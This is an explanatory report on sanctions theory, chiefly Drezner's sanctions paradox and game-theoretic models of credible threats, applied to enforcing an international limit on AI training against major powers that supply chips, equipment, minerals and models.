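# The Sanctions Paradox and the Credibility of Costly Threats Against Major Powers

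## What an economic threat is, and why one against an AI producer hurts its maker

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that one state imposes on another, or threatens to impose, to change what the other does. Athens restricted trade with the city of Megara as early as 432 BCE. In 2023, more than 500 sanctions cases were active worldwide, according to *International Economic Sanctions*, a survey by US Federal Reserve economist Iacoviello (2025).

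Sanctions are also an obvious way to enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Suppose a group of states agrees to limit the training of very powerful AI systems, and one member breaks the limit. The others threaten to stop trading chips, machinery or minerals with it until it complies. The violator is one of the world's largest economies, so carrying out the threat would hurt the states that made it, and the violator must decide whether to believe them.

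Political scientists have studied versions of this question for decades, mostly without considering AI. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argued that states threaten adversaries most readily but win their largest concessions from allies. This complicates enforcing an AI agreement, because the most likely violators include both a rival of many of the enforcing states and those states' most powerful ally.

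### Sender, target and demand

Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act by a state or coalition (the sender) to disrupt economic exchange with another state (the target) unless the target gives in to "an articulated political demand". The exchange can be trade, aid, loans or access to frozen assets. The demand separates a sanction from ordinary trade policy. A tariff that protects steelmakers becomes a sanction when the government offers to drop it in return for, say, the release of a prisoner.

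One of Drezner's examples shows all the parts of an economic threat. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to get Israel to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli government refused, then lost the June 1992 election. Its successor agreed that August to stop building in return for the guarantees.

A sanctions dispute has a threat stage, before the sanctions take effect, and an imposition stage after it. If the target gives way during the threat stage, neither side loses any trade. If it holds out and the sender imposes the sanctions, both sides take losses until one of them yields. Each side's losses during that time are its cost of deadlock.

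A threat is credible when the target believes the sender would carry it out if defied. The target can misjudge this, doubting a determined sender or giving in to one that is bluffing. Drezner notes that a sender loses nothing when its threat works, so states have reason to make threats they would never carry out, and targets know this.

The target must also believe the sender's assurance that the sanctions will end, or never begin, if it complies. Iacoviello, drawing on a 1992 model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers, explains that a target will put its money into adaptation and evasion if it expects the sanctions to stay whatever it does.

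Assurance also distinguishes coercion from denial, which means withholding a good to limit what the target can do, whether or not its policy changes. US rules on selling advanced chips to China are the standard example. Iacoviello sees little prospect that Washington will lift its limits on chipmaking technology in the foreseeable future, whatever China does. Denial of this kind succeeds if it leaves the target with less computing power, while coercion has to change the target's policy, preferably before anyone stops trading. Only coercion depends on what the target believes about the sender's intentions.

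In practice a government may want both, which weakens its threat. A state told to "stop this training run or lose your chips" will ask whether the chips were going to keep coming anyway. If it suspects the sender was looking for an excuse to cut it off, it has little reason to stop.

### Why the sender's own cost raises doubt

A parent is driving two children to a rented cottage by the sea. The children are fighting in the back seat, and the parent threatens to turn the car round and cancel the holiday if they don't stop. They carry on because they know that the parent has paid for the cottage, has taken the week off work and wants to be on the beach at least as much as they do. They might well have stopped if the parent had threatened to skip the ice cream. That is a far smaller punishment than losing the holiday, but the children would be more likely to believe that the parent would carry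 it out.

Governments have given targets reason for the same doubt. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, restricted Italy's access to credit and military goods but not to oil, which Iacoviello calls the one commodity that mattered most. The members were willing to impose sanctions, but they left out the most effective one because they worried that an oil embargo would hurt their own economies and might widen the war. Italy kept fighting, and the coalition eventually abandoned the sanctions.

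### Who supplies what in AI

How much a sender would suffer depends on what it buys from the target and sells to it. In AI, this trade runs through a long production chain that no single state controls. A few firms, mostly American, design the specialized chips that run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. South Korean and American firms supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The finished chips go into data centers, where developers train and run their models. Several stages of the chain also use refined minerals, many of them from China.

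The figures below come from three sources. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each step. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) is an overview by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* is a yearly survey by Stanford HAI, a university institute.

| Part of AI production | Main holder | Size of the hold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
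| Data centers | United States | 5,427, over ten times any other country | Stanford HAI |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Whole market | Akimitsu |
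| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | Akimitsu |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | Akimitsu |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | Akimitsu |

China also has its own small chip industry, led by Huawei, which builds its processors through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

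The models themselves can be supplied in two ways. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on servers they control and sell access. A government can cut off that access overnight. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. The restriction lasted about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Washington cited national security, so the episode looks more like denial than coercion, but it showed that a state can turn off a model abroad.

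Chinese developers lead in the other kind of supply, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that by August 2026 the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Google's count for the year was 418 million and Meta's was 227 million. Chinese models also lead in usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models. They accounted for about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in one week of November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter is a single platform,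 and large companies often buy from developers directly.

This lead gives China less leverage than the download counts suggest, though, because nobody can recall a model that a foreign company has already copied to its own machines. China could withhold future versions, but that would hurt slowly, whereas a halt in gallium exports would start to hurt as soon as stocks ran down.

A central AI producer is a state whose chips, equipment, minerals, cloud services or models other states cannot quickly replace. Several states in the table qualify, including some that few people consider AI powers.

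### The United States as a target

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 percent in China. A limit on large training runs would constrain the United States more than any other country, and the United States would also be the state best equipped to break it. Discussions of sanctions over AI usually assume that the United States would impose them on China, but the distribution of hardware gives no reason to assume this.

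It could not easily do so alone for long. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that American design and cloud firms depend on Asian fabrication, memory and assembly, while the Asian plants depend on foreign equipment and materials. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could each cut off the supply of new American AI chips, and China could restrict the supply of minerals. Draft AI agreements propose other measures against countries that stay outside them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, includes a possible ban on renting chips through the cloud. Such measures would do much less against a country that owns most of the cloud infrastructure.

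The United States is less exposed than China to shocks in semiconductor supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed, and TSMC is building several plants in Arizona. The United States also has more means to retaliate. A credible threat to restrict its chip supply is still at least possible, but the harder problem is whether states that rely on American technology would carry it out.

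### Four ways the cost comes back

Lost sales are the easiest cost to count. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that US firms could lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. A complete break is the most expensive case, and the paper's publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that argues for keeping export controls to a minimum. Even so, the figure is a useful corrective to the historical average. Iacoviello cites an estimate that senders typically bear costs equal to 1 or 2 percent of their trade with the target, but many past targets were small economies with few ties to world markets. The sender's loss would be just as serious if the United States were the target. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a Taiwanese embargo would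 cut TSMC off from the main buyers of its AI chips.

A sender that stops buying from the target loses supplies as well. Akimitsu shows why the price of an input is a poor guide to this danger. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, then a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

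Here C is the cost of one unit of the product and p is the price of the input. Suppose, for illustration, that gallium accounts for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. A 10 percent rise in its price would then raise the cost of the chip by only a hundredth of one percent. But if gallium is unavailable, the manufacturer cannot make the chip at any price. For minerals like this, a sender has to ask whether it could manage without the input. Losing access to American models and cloud services would be less severe, because a user can move to a Chinese open-weight model, accepting any loss of quality and trust.

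A sender can reduce this loss by exempting the imports it cannot do without. But the target decides how to retaliate, and it will withhold whatever hurts the sender most. China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, as Akimitsu recounts, and a year later it barred American buyers from both metals. Gallium then became much more expensive everywhere except in China. The United States could answer a sanction by repeating the June 2026 order, this time with a demand attached.

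The fourth cost, which comes later and may outlast the dispute, is that the target and others who have watched find different partners. In Long's model, South Korean firms gain about $21 billion in sales from the break between the United States and China, firms in the European Union $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. Most of the switching in the first year would therefore be to third countries, and a broad coalition could prevent it by including those countries. It could do less about the target's efforts to build its own supply. Huawei's separate supply chain grew out of earlier US controls and accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, a modest share that other suppliers would otherwise have had.

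Allies can switch suppliers too. During the June 2026 restriction, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) expected Anthropic to lose substantial revenue from business customers. It also warned of a serious rift between the United States and its allies, who had just lost access to Anthropic's most powerful models. The restriction lasted three weeks, which was probably too short to test the prediction.

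Unlike the other three costs, switching can begin during the threat stage. A state that fears sanctions has reason to find new suppliers, and its old ones lose the business even if no one imposes sanctions. The League's 1935 sanctions did not target Germany, but the possibility that it would be next led it to pursue economic self-sufficiency through the rest of the decade.

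## Drezner's model: why adversaries are threatened most and allies concede most

The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq on August 6, 1990, days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait. All of Iraq's major trading partners took part, and the country lost the equivalent of about half its pre-war national product, far more than sanctions had cost any other target in the twentieth century. That December, the sanctions researchers Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott told Congress that the pressure would force Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take more than a year. Iraq had given up no territory by early 1991, when the United States and its partners drove its army out rather than wait longer for sanctions to work. For years afterwards, Iraq met further UN demands only when military threats accompanied them.

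Drezner opens *The Sanctions Paradox* by comparing this failure with the United States' decision a year later to withhold loan guarantees from Israel. Israel stood to lose much less than Iraq. The United States acted alone and did not threaten force, Congress was reluctant, and President George H. W. Bush had to defy one of the most powerful foreign policy lobbies in Washington. Israel still agreed to freeze new settlements.

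The comparison is imperfect. Pausing house construction is a smaller concession than giving up a conquered country. Washington also wanted Saddam out of power, although it never formally demanded this, so he had good reason to doubt that compliance would end the sanctions. And Israel conceded only after a new government replaced the one Washington had pressed.

Two Korean cases later in the book are a better match. The United States pressed South Korea in the mid-1970s, and North Korea in the early 1990s, to stop trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Drezner judges that refusing would have cost the two countries roughly the same. South Korea gave way under the threat of sanctions. North Korea held out for a reward. According to *The trouble with carrots* (Drezner 1999), it got fuel oil and Western investment in two civilian reactors, while the most important inspections of its nuclear sites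 were put off until the end of the decade. Since the demand and the cost of refusing were about the same, something else about the two relationships must explain the different outcomes.

### What a target gives away when it concedes

Drezner explains this pattern by conflict expectations, meaning how many future disputes two states expect to have with each other. A target that gives in loses what it concedes and may also be weaker in the next dispute. If it grants the sender a military base, for example, the sender can later use that base to threaten it. The target also gains a reputation for giving in. These effects on later disputes don't matter much to a state that expects few of them, but a state that expects many will count the sender's gain as its own loss.

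A sender is therefore more willing to threaten an adversary than an ally. If sanctions would cost an adversary more than they would cost the sender, a deadlock leaves the sender poorer but stronger relative to the adversary, and it may accept that tradeoff. Against an ally, the sender has little use for the relative gain and cares mainly about the lost business, so it threatens sanctions only if they would cost it very little.

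A rival is also more stubborn than an ally because it is thinking about the next dispute as well as this one. An ally can compare what it would lose under sanctions with what it would lose by complying, and choose the smaller loss. The paradox is that senders get the least from the states they are most willing to threaten. Drezner's predictions fit in four cells, where "the gap in costs" means how much more the target would lose from a deadlock than the sender would.

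| | Few future disputes expected (allies) | Many future disputes expected (adversaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap in costs | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Small gap in costs | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

The breakup of the Soviet Union gave Drezner a convenient test. Russia made similar demands of fourteen newly independent neighbors and had economic leverage over them, but some were friendly to Moscow and others were not. Russia coerced its adversaries more often, at greater cost to itself, and got far more from its allies. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), who later checked the model in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, agree that it explained Russia's dealings in the 1990s quite well.

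### A simplified version with numbers

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, models the argument as a game between a sender and a target. The arithmetic below is a simplified illustration, and its equations are not Drezner's.

Let c<sub>T</sub> be the target's cost of deadlock and c<sub>S</sub> the sender's. Each side values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times the other side's payoff, where k runs from 0 to 1 and rises with conflict expectations. At k = 0 a state doesn't care how the other fares, while at k = 1 it would give up a dollar to make its rival lose a dollar.

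The sender first decides whether to threaten sanctions. If it does, the target either refuses or concedes something worth x, which the sender gains and the target loses. If the target refuses, the sender either imposes the sanctions or drops the matter. Both sides get zero if the sender drops the matter or never makes the threat.

The way to solve a game like this is to begin with the last decision. If the sender imposes sanctions, it loses c<sub>S</sub> but counts k times the target's loss as a gain. It will prefer deadlock to dropping the matter only if

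$$k\,c_T > c_S$$

The target can work this out too. If the condition fails, it knows that the sender would back down, and it can safely refuse. If the condition holds, the target must choose between deadlock, which is worth −c<sub>T</sub> + k·c<sub>S</sub> to it, and a concession, which is worth −x − k·x because it minds both its own loss and the sender's gain. The largest concession it will make is therefore

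$$x_{max} = \frac{c_T - k\,c_S}{1+k}$$

Suppose deadlock would cost the target 10. The table gives the largest concession for an ally (k = 0.3) and an adversary (k = 0.9) at three levels of cost to the sender.

| Sender's cost of deadlock | Ally (k = 0.3) | Adversary (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 6 | No credible threat | 2.4 |
| 12 | No credible threat | No credible threat |

The first two rows reproduce Drezner's four cells. When the sender's cost is 2, it can threaten either an ally or an adversary, and the ally concedes much more. When the cost rises to 6, the sender would rather drop a dispute with an ally than accept a deadlock, because 0.3 × 10 is 3, which is less than the cost. It would still carry out the threat against an adversary, since 0.9 × 10 is 9, but it would win only 2.4.

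Some rivalry helps the sender, because its threat is credible only when k is above c<sub>S</sub>/c<sub>T</sub>. Beyond that point, raising k shrinks the concession, so the best relationship for the sender is one just hostile enough to make the threat credible. Putting k = c<sub>S</sub>/c<sub>T</sub> into the second formula gives c<sub>T</sub> − c<sub>S</sub>, so the concession can never exceed the difference between the two sides' costs. The limit is 8 when the sender's cost is 2, and 4 when it is 6.

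Hurting the target more also wins fewer extra concessions from an adversary than from an ally. Each extra unit of cost to the target increases an ally's concessions by 0.77 and an adversary's by 0.53. Drezner thinks the return is even smaller in practice, so he doubts that more trade with an adversary would bring much more leverage over it.

### Why senders ever threaten their allies

The upper left cell of Drezner's table requires a sanction that hurts an ally badly and costs the sender almost nothing. Withholding promised aid is the obvious candidate. The sender loses nothing by doing this, so c<sub>S</sub> is zero and even a small k makes the threat credible. The Israeli loan guarantees were close to this, although withholding them hurt Bush politically.

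Ordinary trade is different because the seller profits from it. In 1996 the United States passed the Helms-Burton Act, which threatened foreign companies that did business in Cuba. Drezner recounts that such threats often work on the companies, which usually value the American market more than the sanctioned country's. But the companies' home governments took the law as an attack on their sovereignty. Most were American allies and large trading partners, and a trade war with them would have been expensive. The Clinton administration made a deal with the European Union not to enforce the law against European companies.

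If the United States broke an AI agreement, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could hurt it by withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them. But these goods are also ordinary trade, so these allies have much to lose, and they expect relatively few disputes with the United States. They may therefore belong in the lower left cell, where the sender makes no threat. China expects many disputes with the United States and could more credibly threaten to withhold minerals, but the United States would be reluctant to concede to it. If China were the violator, it would be similarly reluctant to concede to an American threat.

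Drezner treats conflict expectations as fixed during a dispute, but concedes that this is a weakness because sanctions might themselves make two states expect more conflict. He also uses alliances as a rough measure of conflict expectations, and warns that when two states are neither firm allies nor lasting rivals, a researcher could choose the label after seeing the outcome. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models may have moved some American allies a little toward this middle category. If so, the simplified version of the model suggests that their threats have become easier to believe, but that the United States would concede less to the threats it believes.

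### When the sender would lose more than the target

The bottom row of the numerical table matters most for sanctions against a major power. If the sender would lose 12 and the target 10, k would have to exceed 1.2 for the threat to be credible, which means the sender would have to care more about its rival's losses than about its own. Drezner reaches the same conclusion in *The trouble with carrots*, where he writes that the threat "cannot be credible" unless the target would lose more than the sender.

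A sender might still carry out such a threat for reasons the model leaves out. It might want to discourage other states from breaking the agreement, or it might value the slower AI development that the sanctions would cause even if the violator never complied. With these numbers, such reasons would have to be worth more than 3 to justify carrying out the threat against an adversary, where the relative gain is already worth 9, and more than 9 against an ally, where the relative gain is worth only 3.

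Suppose instead that a treaty or law forces the sender to impose the sanctions, and the target knows it. The ally will now concede up to 4.9. The adversary will concede nothing, because it counts the sender's loss of 12 as a gain of 10.8, which exceeds its own loss of 10. This result depends on a very hostile relationship and disappears once k falls below 0.83. Still, credibility alone may not be enough against a bitter rival if the sanctions would hurt the sender more than the rival.

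It is also hard to force a government to impose sanctions. Congress has tried by passing laws that require sanctions when a foreign state fails to meet some standard. These laws are meant to remove the president's choice, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. Drezner objects that the president still has discretion, because an executive agency decides whether the foreign state has met the standard, and most of the laws also allow a waiver in the national interest. The Clinton administration certified Mexico as a responsible partner in drug prevention but refused to certify Colombia, although the two had very similar records. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would have the same weakness if each member could decide for itself whether a violation had occurred.

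### Demands with no halfway point

The calculations so far apply when the target can offer part of what the sender wants. Drezner adds that if the demand is not negotiable, a long deadlock becomes a distinct possibility. Suppose the sender will accept nothing worth less than 5, and deadlock would cost it 2. An ally will concede up to 7.2, so it complies. An adversary refuses because it will concede at most 4.3. The sender prefers deadlock to backing down, so it imposes sanctions that may last for years.

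Drezner expects a sender to threaten an adversary first and offer an inducement only if the threat fails. The sender doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, and it doesn't want to strengthen a rival by rewarding it. The United States followed this order with North Korea. It could not accept half a nuclear weapons program without weakening the rules against proliferation everywhere, and it ended up giving inducements for the concession it could not get through coercion.

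A demand to obey a limit on AI training would probably be hard to divide, like the demand on North Korea. A violator could concede partly by training a somewhat smaller model, but the members of an agreement would have chosen the limit because they thought it dangerous to exceed, and if one violator bargained for a higher limit, others would ask for the same. Drezner advises governments to fit their demands to the relationship and to expect less from an adversary than from an ally. The members of an AI agreement could not easily follow this advice, because they would need the same compliance from both.

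### Two rival explanations

Most scholars before Drezner thought sanctions rarely worked, and they had two explanations for why governments kept using them. One was domestic politics. When a foreign government does something outrageous, voters want their leaders to respond. War is too costly and inaction looks weak, so leaders impose sanctions even if they don't expect them to work.

The same writers used the target's domestic politics to explain why sanctions fail. Citizens may rally round a government under foreign attack, as Johan Galtung found in his study of white-ruled Rhodesia. Some rulers benefit from an embargo because it weakens exporters, who would prefer to give in, and lets the government decide who gets scarce goods. Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader, used the UN embargo to reward friendly companies and punish political rivals. If this account is right, democracies should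 impose sanctions more often than other states, and targets should concede more when their governments are unstable or when sanctions hurt the elite as much as everyone else.

Drezner accepts that domestic pressures exist but argues that they can push either way. A weak leader may give in to save the economy, or may depend so heavily on hardliners that giving in would end the government. In his statistical tests, domestic politics could not explain when senders begin to coerce, and it explained the results only somewhat better. There is some evidence against him on when coercion begins. In a dissertation on sanctions from 1950 to 1989, Lektzian found that democracies used them more than autocracies did, as the domestic account predicts. He also found that democracies were less likely to sanction each other, which Drezner's model could explain equally well if democracies expect fewer disputes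 among themselves.

Drezner also thinks earlier researchers studied the wrong cases. Disputes between adversaries attract publicity. President Boris Yeltsin announced Russia's economic pressure on Ukraine on national television, while Russia said little about its pressure on Belarus and Central Asia, which worked much better. The targets there rarely complained in public. Researchers who picked famous cases therefore picked mostly failures. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) later added that a target willing to concede has strong reason to do so before sanctions begin, when the dispute attracts the least attention.

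The other explanation was that sanctions work as signals. They seldom move a target by themselves, on this account, but they can warn it that something worse is coming, such as a wider embargo or an invasion. Haiti's military rulers lived under American sanctions from 1991 to 1994 and agreed to leave when US negotiators told them the 82nd Airborne Division was on its way. A sanction that is expensive for the sender makes a better warning because a bluffing government would be less willing to pay for it. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued that the expense can also persuade other states to join the sanctions.

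Drezner's statistical tests did not support this account, but it raises a problem that his model does not settle. In the numerical example, raising the sender's cost from 2 to 6 ends its threats against an ally and cuts an adversary's concession almost in half. If signaling matters, the same increase might win a larger concession by showing that the sender was serious. The predictions differ because the target in the example already knows the sender's costs and how much the sender minds the target's gains, so it learns nothing from a costly gesture. A government that had broken an AI agreement would have to guess at both.

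## When theory says a threat that hurts the sender will be believed

Most formal models of sanctions start with the same three choices as Drezner's: the sender threatens or does nothing, the target complies or defies, and the sender imposes the sanctions or backs down. Drezner's model assumes that each side knows the other's costs, but real governments usually have to guess, which changes the game a good deal.

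### Two conditions

The sender's last choice is the simplest. Imposing the sanctions costs it c<sub>S</sub>, but also brings some benefit R that it would not get by backing down. R includes the relative gain from a rival's loss (k·c<sub>T</sub> in the earlier formula) and any other reason to act, such as the sender's reputation for keeping its word. The sender carries out its threat if

$$R > c_S$$

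The target knows what the violation is worth to it, v, but it doesn't know R. It has to estimate the probability p that the sender will act. Defiance is worth v minus an expected loss of p·c<sub>T</sub>, while compliance is worth zero, so the target complies if

$$p\,c_T > v$$

Suppose a prohibited training run is worth 4 to the target and sanctions would cost it 10. The target will comply if it thinks the probability of sanctions, p, is above 0.4, so the sender doesn't have to convince it that sanctions are likely. If the run were worth 9, p would have to exceed 0.9. If it were worth more than 10, even certain sanctions wouldn't deter the target.

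The two conditions are connected, because a target that can't see R can still estimate c<sub>S</sub> from trade figures. If it thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, it will put the chance that R exceeds c<sub>S</sub> at 1 − c<sub>S</sub>/10.

| Sender's cost | Target's belief p | Expected loss, p × 10 | Response if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | Complies |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | Complies |
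| 8 | 0.2 | 2 | Defies |

The threat stops working when the sender's cost reaches 6. Below that, a higher cost makes the target doubt the threat more, but not enough to risk defying it.

A sender whose threat is failing may make it even less credible by threatening a harsher sanction. Suppose a sanction costs the target 10 and the sender 5, and the sender threatens to double it, which doubles both costs. The target thinks R can't exceed the sender's new cost of 10, so it ignores the threat. Halving the original sanction instead raises p to 0.75, but the target's expected loss is then only 3.75, just short of the 4 needed to stop the violation. The original sanction is therefore the most persuasive of the three. Eaton and Engers (1992), using a different argument in *Sanctions*, also found that a sanction that does less harm to the target can sometimes be more effective.

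### Why anyone imposes sanctions at all

Suppose both sides know all these numbers. If R is below c<sub>S</sub>, the target would know the threat was empty and ignore it, so the sender has no reason to make it. If R is above c<sub>S</sub>, the target knows that the sender would impose sanctions, and it complies if the violation is worth less than the sanctions would cost it. If the violation is worth more, the target can still offer to give up part of it. Sanctions would leave both sides worse off than some partial concession, so they have reason to agree on one beforehand. Drezner concludes that with full information and perfectly divisible demands, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions.

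This holds even for adversaries, although they have less room to bargain. In the earlier example, where the sender would lose 2 and the target 10 in a deadlock, an adversary would concede at most 4.3 and the sender would accept no less than 3.7. For an ally, the range is 0.8 to 7.2.

Governments do impose sanctions, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Drezner sorts the possible reasons using a list that the political scientist James Fearon drew up to explain why rational states fight wars they could have avoided by bargaining:

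- **Private information.** Each side knows its own resolve better than the other does, and it can't settle the matter by announcing it. A target that would give in has every reason to pretend that it wouldn't.
- **Indivisible issues.** Some demands have no halfway point, like the one on North Korea.
- **Inability to commit.** A target may fear that the sender will use today's concession to extract another one tomorrow, and the sender can't bind itself not to.

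Drezner's account of deadlock combines indivisible demands with the inability to commit. Other models combine indivisible demands with private information. In Alastair Smith's model, the sender doesn't know how determined the target is, and the target can give in at any moment. A target that gives in does so early, often before the sanctions begin. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers study the same uncertainty in a single round. Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou also make the target uncertain of the sender's resolve. All these models predict that threatening sanctions wins more concessions than imposing them.

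### One hundred threats

Morgan and Miers never published their model, but Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) set it out in full in *Talking to the Hand*. It adds a move to the game in which a target that has defied the threat can still give in after sanctions begin, having lost only part of c<sub>T</sub>.

This gives the target a way to test the sender. Suppose the target from the first example, which values the violation at 4, would lose 4 before it could get the sanctions lifted. If it defies the threat, it gains 4 if the sender backs down and loses 4 if the sender acts, so it will defy the threat unless p is at least 0.5. The threshold was 0.4 when its refusal was final.

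Suppose that of 100 threats, 80 are against targets like this one and 20 are against stubborn targets that value the violation at 12 and will never give in. The sender can't tell the two kinds apart. It values compliance at 12, and sanctions cost it 2 if the target soon gives in and 5 if the target holds out.

| Worth of violation to target | Threats | Target complies at threat stage | Sender backs down | Target gives in after imposition | Target holds out under sanctions |
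|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

At these numbers, neither side can gain by changing its behavior. Thirty targets defy the threat, and 10 of them would give in under sanctions. A sender that imposes sanctions has a one-in-three chance of gaining 10 (compliance minus its small cost) and a two-in-three chance of losing 5. On average it gains nothing, so it is willing to act half the time. That makes the 80 persuadable targets indifferent between complying and testing the threat, and 10 of them test it. If more did, the sender would do better to impose sanctions every time, and these targets would do better to comply. The sender would always back down if fewer did, and then all 80 would defy it.

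The threats succeed in 75 cases out of 100. But a researcher who studied only the 15 imposed sanctions would find 5 successes, a rate of one in three, because most of the targets that sanctions could move have already complied. This distortion is called a selection effect. The numbers in this example are invented, so it is a coincidence that the rate is close to the 34 percent that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott reported for the years 1900 to 1990.

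Raising the sender's cost changes the totals only modestly. If sanctions cost the sender 8 when the target holds out and 3.2 when the target soon gives in, about 18 of the 80 persuadable targets test the sender, up from 10, and compliance at the threat stage falls from 70 cases to 62. Imposed sanctions now succeed almost half the time, because more of the targets that defied the sender were only testing it. A high success rate for costly imposed sanctions could therefore mean that the threats were less credible.

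Selection can also make sanctions look better than they are. Baldwin notes in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that governments may use sanctions mostly where they expect to succeed. Researchers who leave out routine trade disputes make sanctions look worse, since those are the disputes sanctions are most likely to settle. Researchers also can't count successes where no threat was made, such as when a country decides not to start a prohibited training run because it expects sanctions.

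### When companies have already adjusted

Morgan and Kobayashi tested six of the model's predictions on threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005 and found almost no support for them. Under the model, for example, targets should give in more readily when the dispute matters more to the sender, but they gave in less readily when the sender's security was at stake. The result is notable because Morgan helped create the model. However, Morgan and Kobayashi used security issues as a rough measure of how much the sender cared, and targets probably also have the most to lose by conceding in security disputes.

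Their explanation is that the standard game treats sanctions as an ongoing cost that ends when the target gives in. In reality, governments make the rules and companies have to adjust by finding new suppliers, changing their products or closing. Most of the cost comes from this adjustment, and once a company has paid it, going back to its old suppliers may be just as expensive.

In the example, the target would then lose the full 10 as soon as sanctions begin. It can no longer test the sender without risking the full loss, so the threshold for p falls back from 0.5 to 0.4 and the threat works slightly better. But if the threat fails, the sanctions have little chance of succeeding, because the target can't recover its losses by giving in. For example, a cloud company that has redesigned its data centers around another supplier's chips might not switch back when an embargo ends, in which case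 an embargo on AI hardware would have most of its coercive power while it was still only a threat.

Felbermayr and Morgan (2024) wrote that researchers had still not convincingly explained why governments impose sanctions, and proposed another bargaining model.

### Sanctions that stop when the target complies

Many disputes are about conduct that continues for years, such as trade policy or compliance with a limit on computing power. In *Sanctions*, the working paper that preceded their 1992 article, Eaton and Engers (1990) study a sender and a target that take turns setting policy.

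The threat of sanctions that would hurt both sides can produce compliance on its own if the sanctions would stop as soon as the target met a stated standard. The sender needs to commit to this only until its next turn. If it instead fixes its sanctions for a period regardless of what the target does, the target may concede nothing, because good behavior won't bring relief until the sender's next turn, and by then the sender may have no reason to reward it.

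How much the target concedes depends on which side would suffer more and which is more patient. In one example, if sanctions were imposed before the target had conceded anything, the target would lose 1 and the sender 0.5. As the target concedes more, it has less left to lose and the sender has more. Once the target has conceded half, each would lose 0.75. Concessions stop roughly there if the two are about equally patient, but a more patient sender gets more. If sanctions would hurt the sender at least as much as the target from the start, an equally patient target can avoid conceding anything, which agrees with Drezner's view that the target must have more to lose.

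### Costs that show resolve and costs that raise doubt

So far, this report has treated the cost of a sanction to the sender as something that weakens the threat. Lisa Martin and others argued that a costly sanction is a more convincing warning. Both claims can be true because they concern costs the sender bears at different times.

When the United States restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, it gave up real business. Baldwin argues that this made President Carter's objections more credible than a diplomatic protest would have been, but he adds that, other things being equal, a sanction is more successful if it costs the sender less. The embargo was already costing the United States money when Moscow judged how serious Carter was. A government that only threatens an embargo has lost nothing yet, and the more the embargo would cost it, the more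 reason the target has to think that it will back down.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a sender can use costs to make a threat believable before acting on it, called sinking costs and tying hands. Leaders sink costs by incurring them in advance, for example by mobilizing troops. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't carry out the threat. Fearon's main example of tying hands is an audience cost, the political damage leaders suffer with voters when they make a public threat and then back down.

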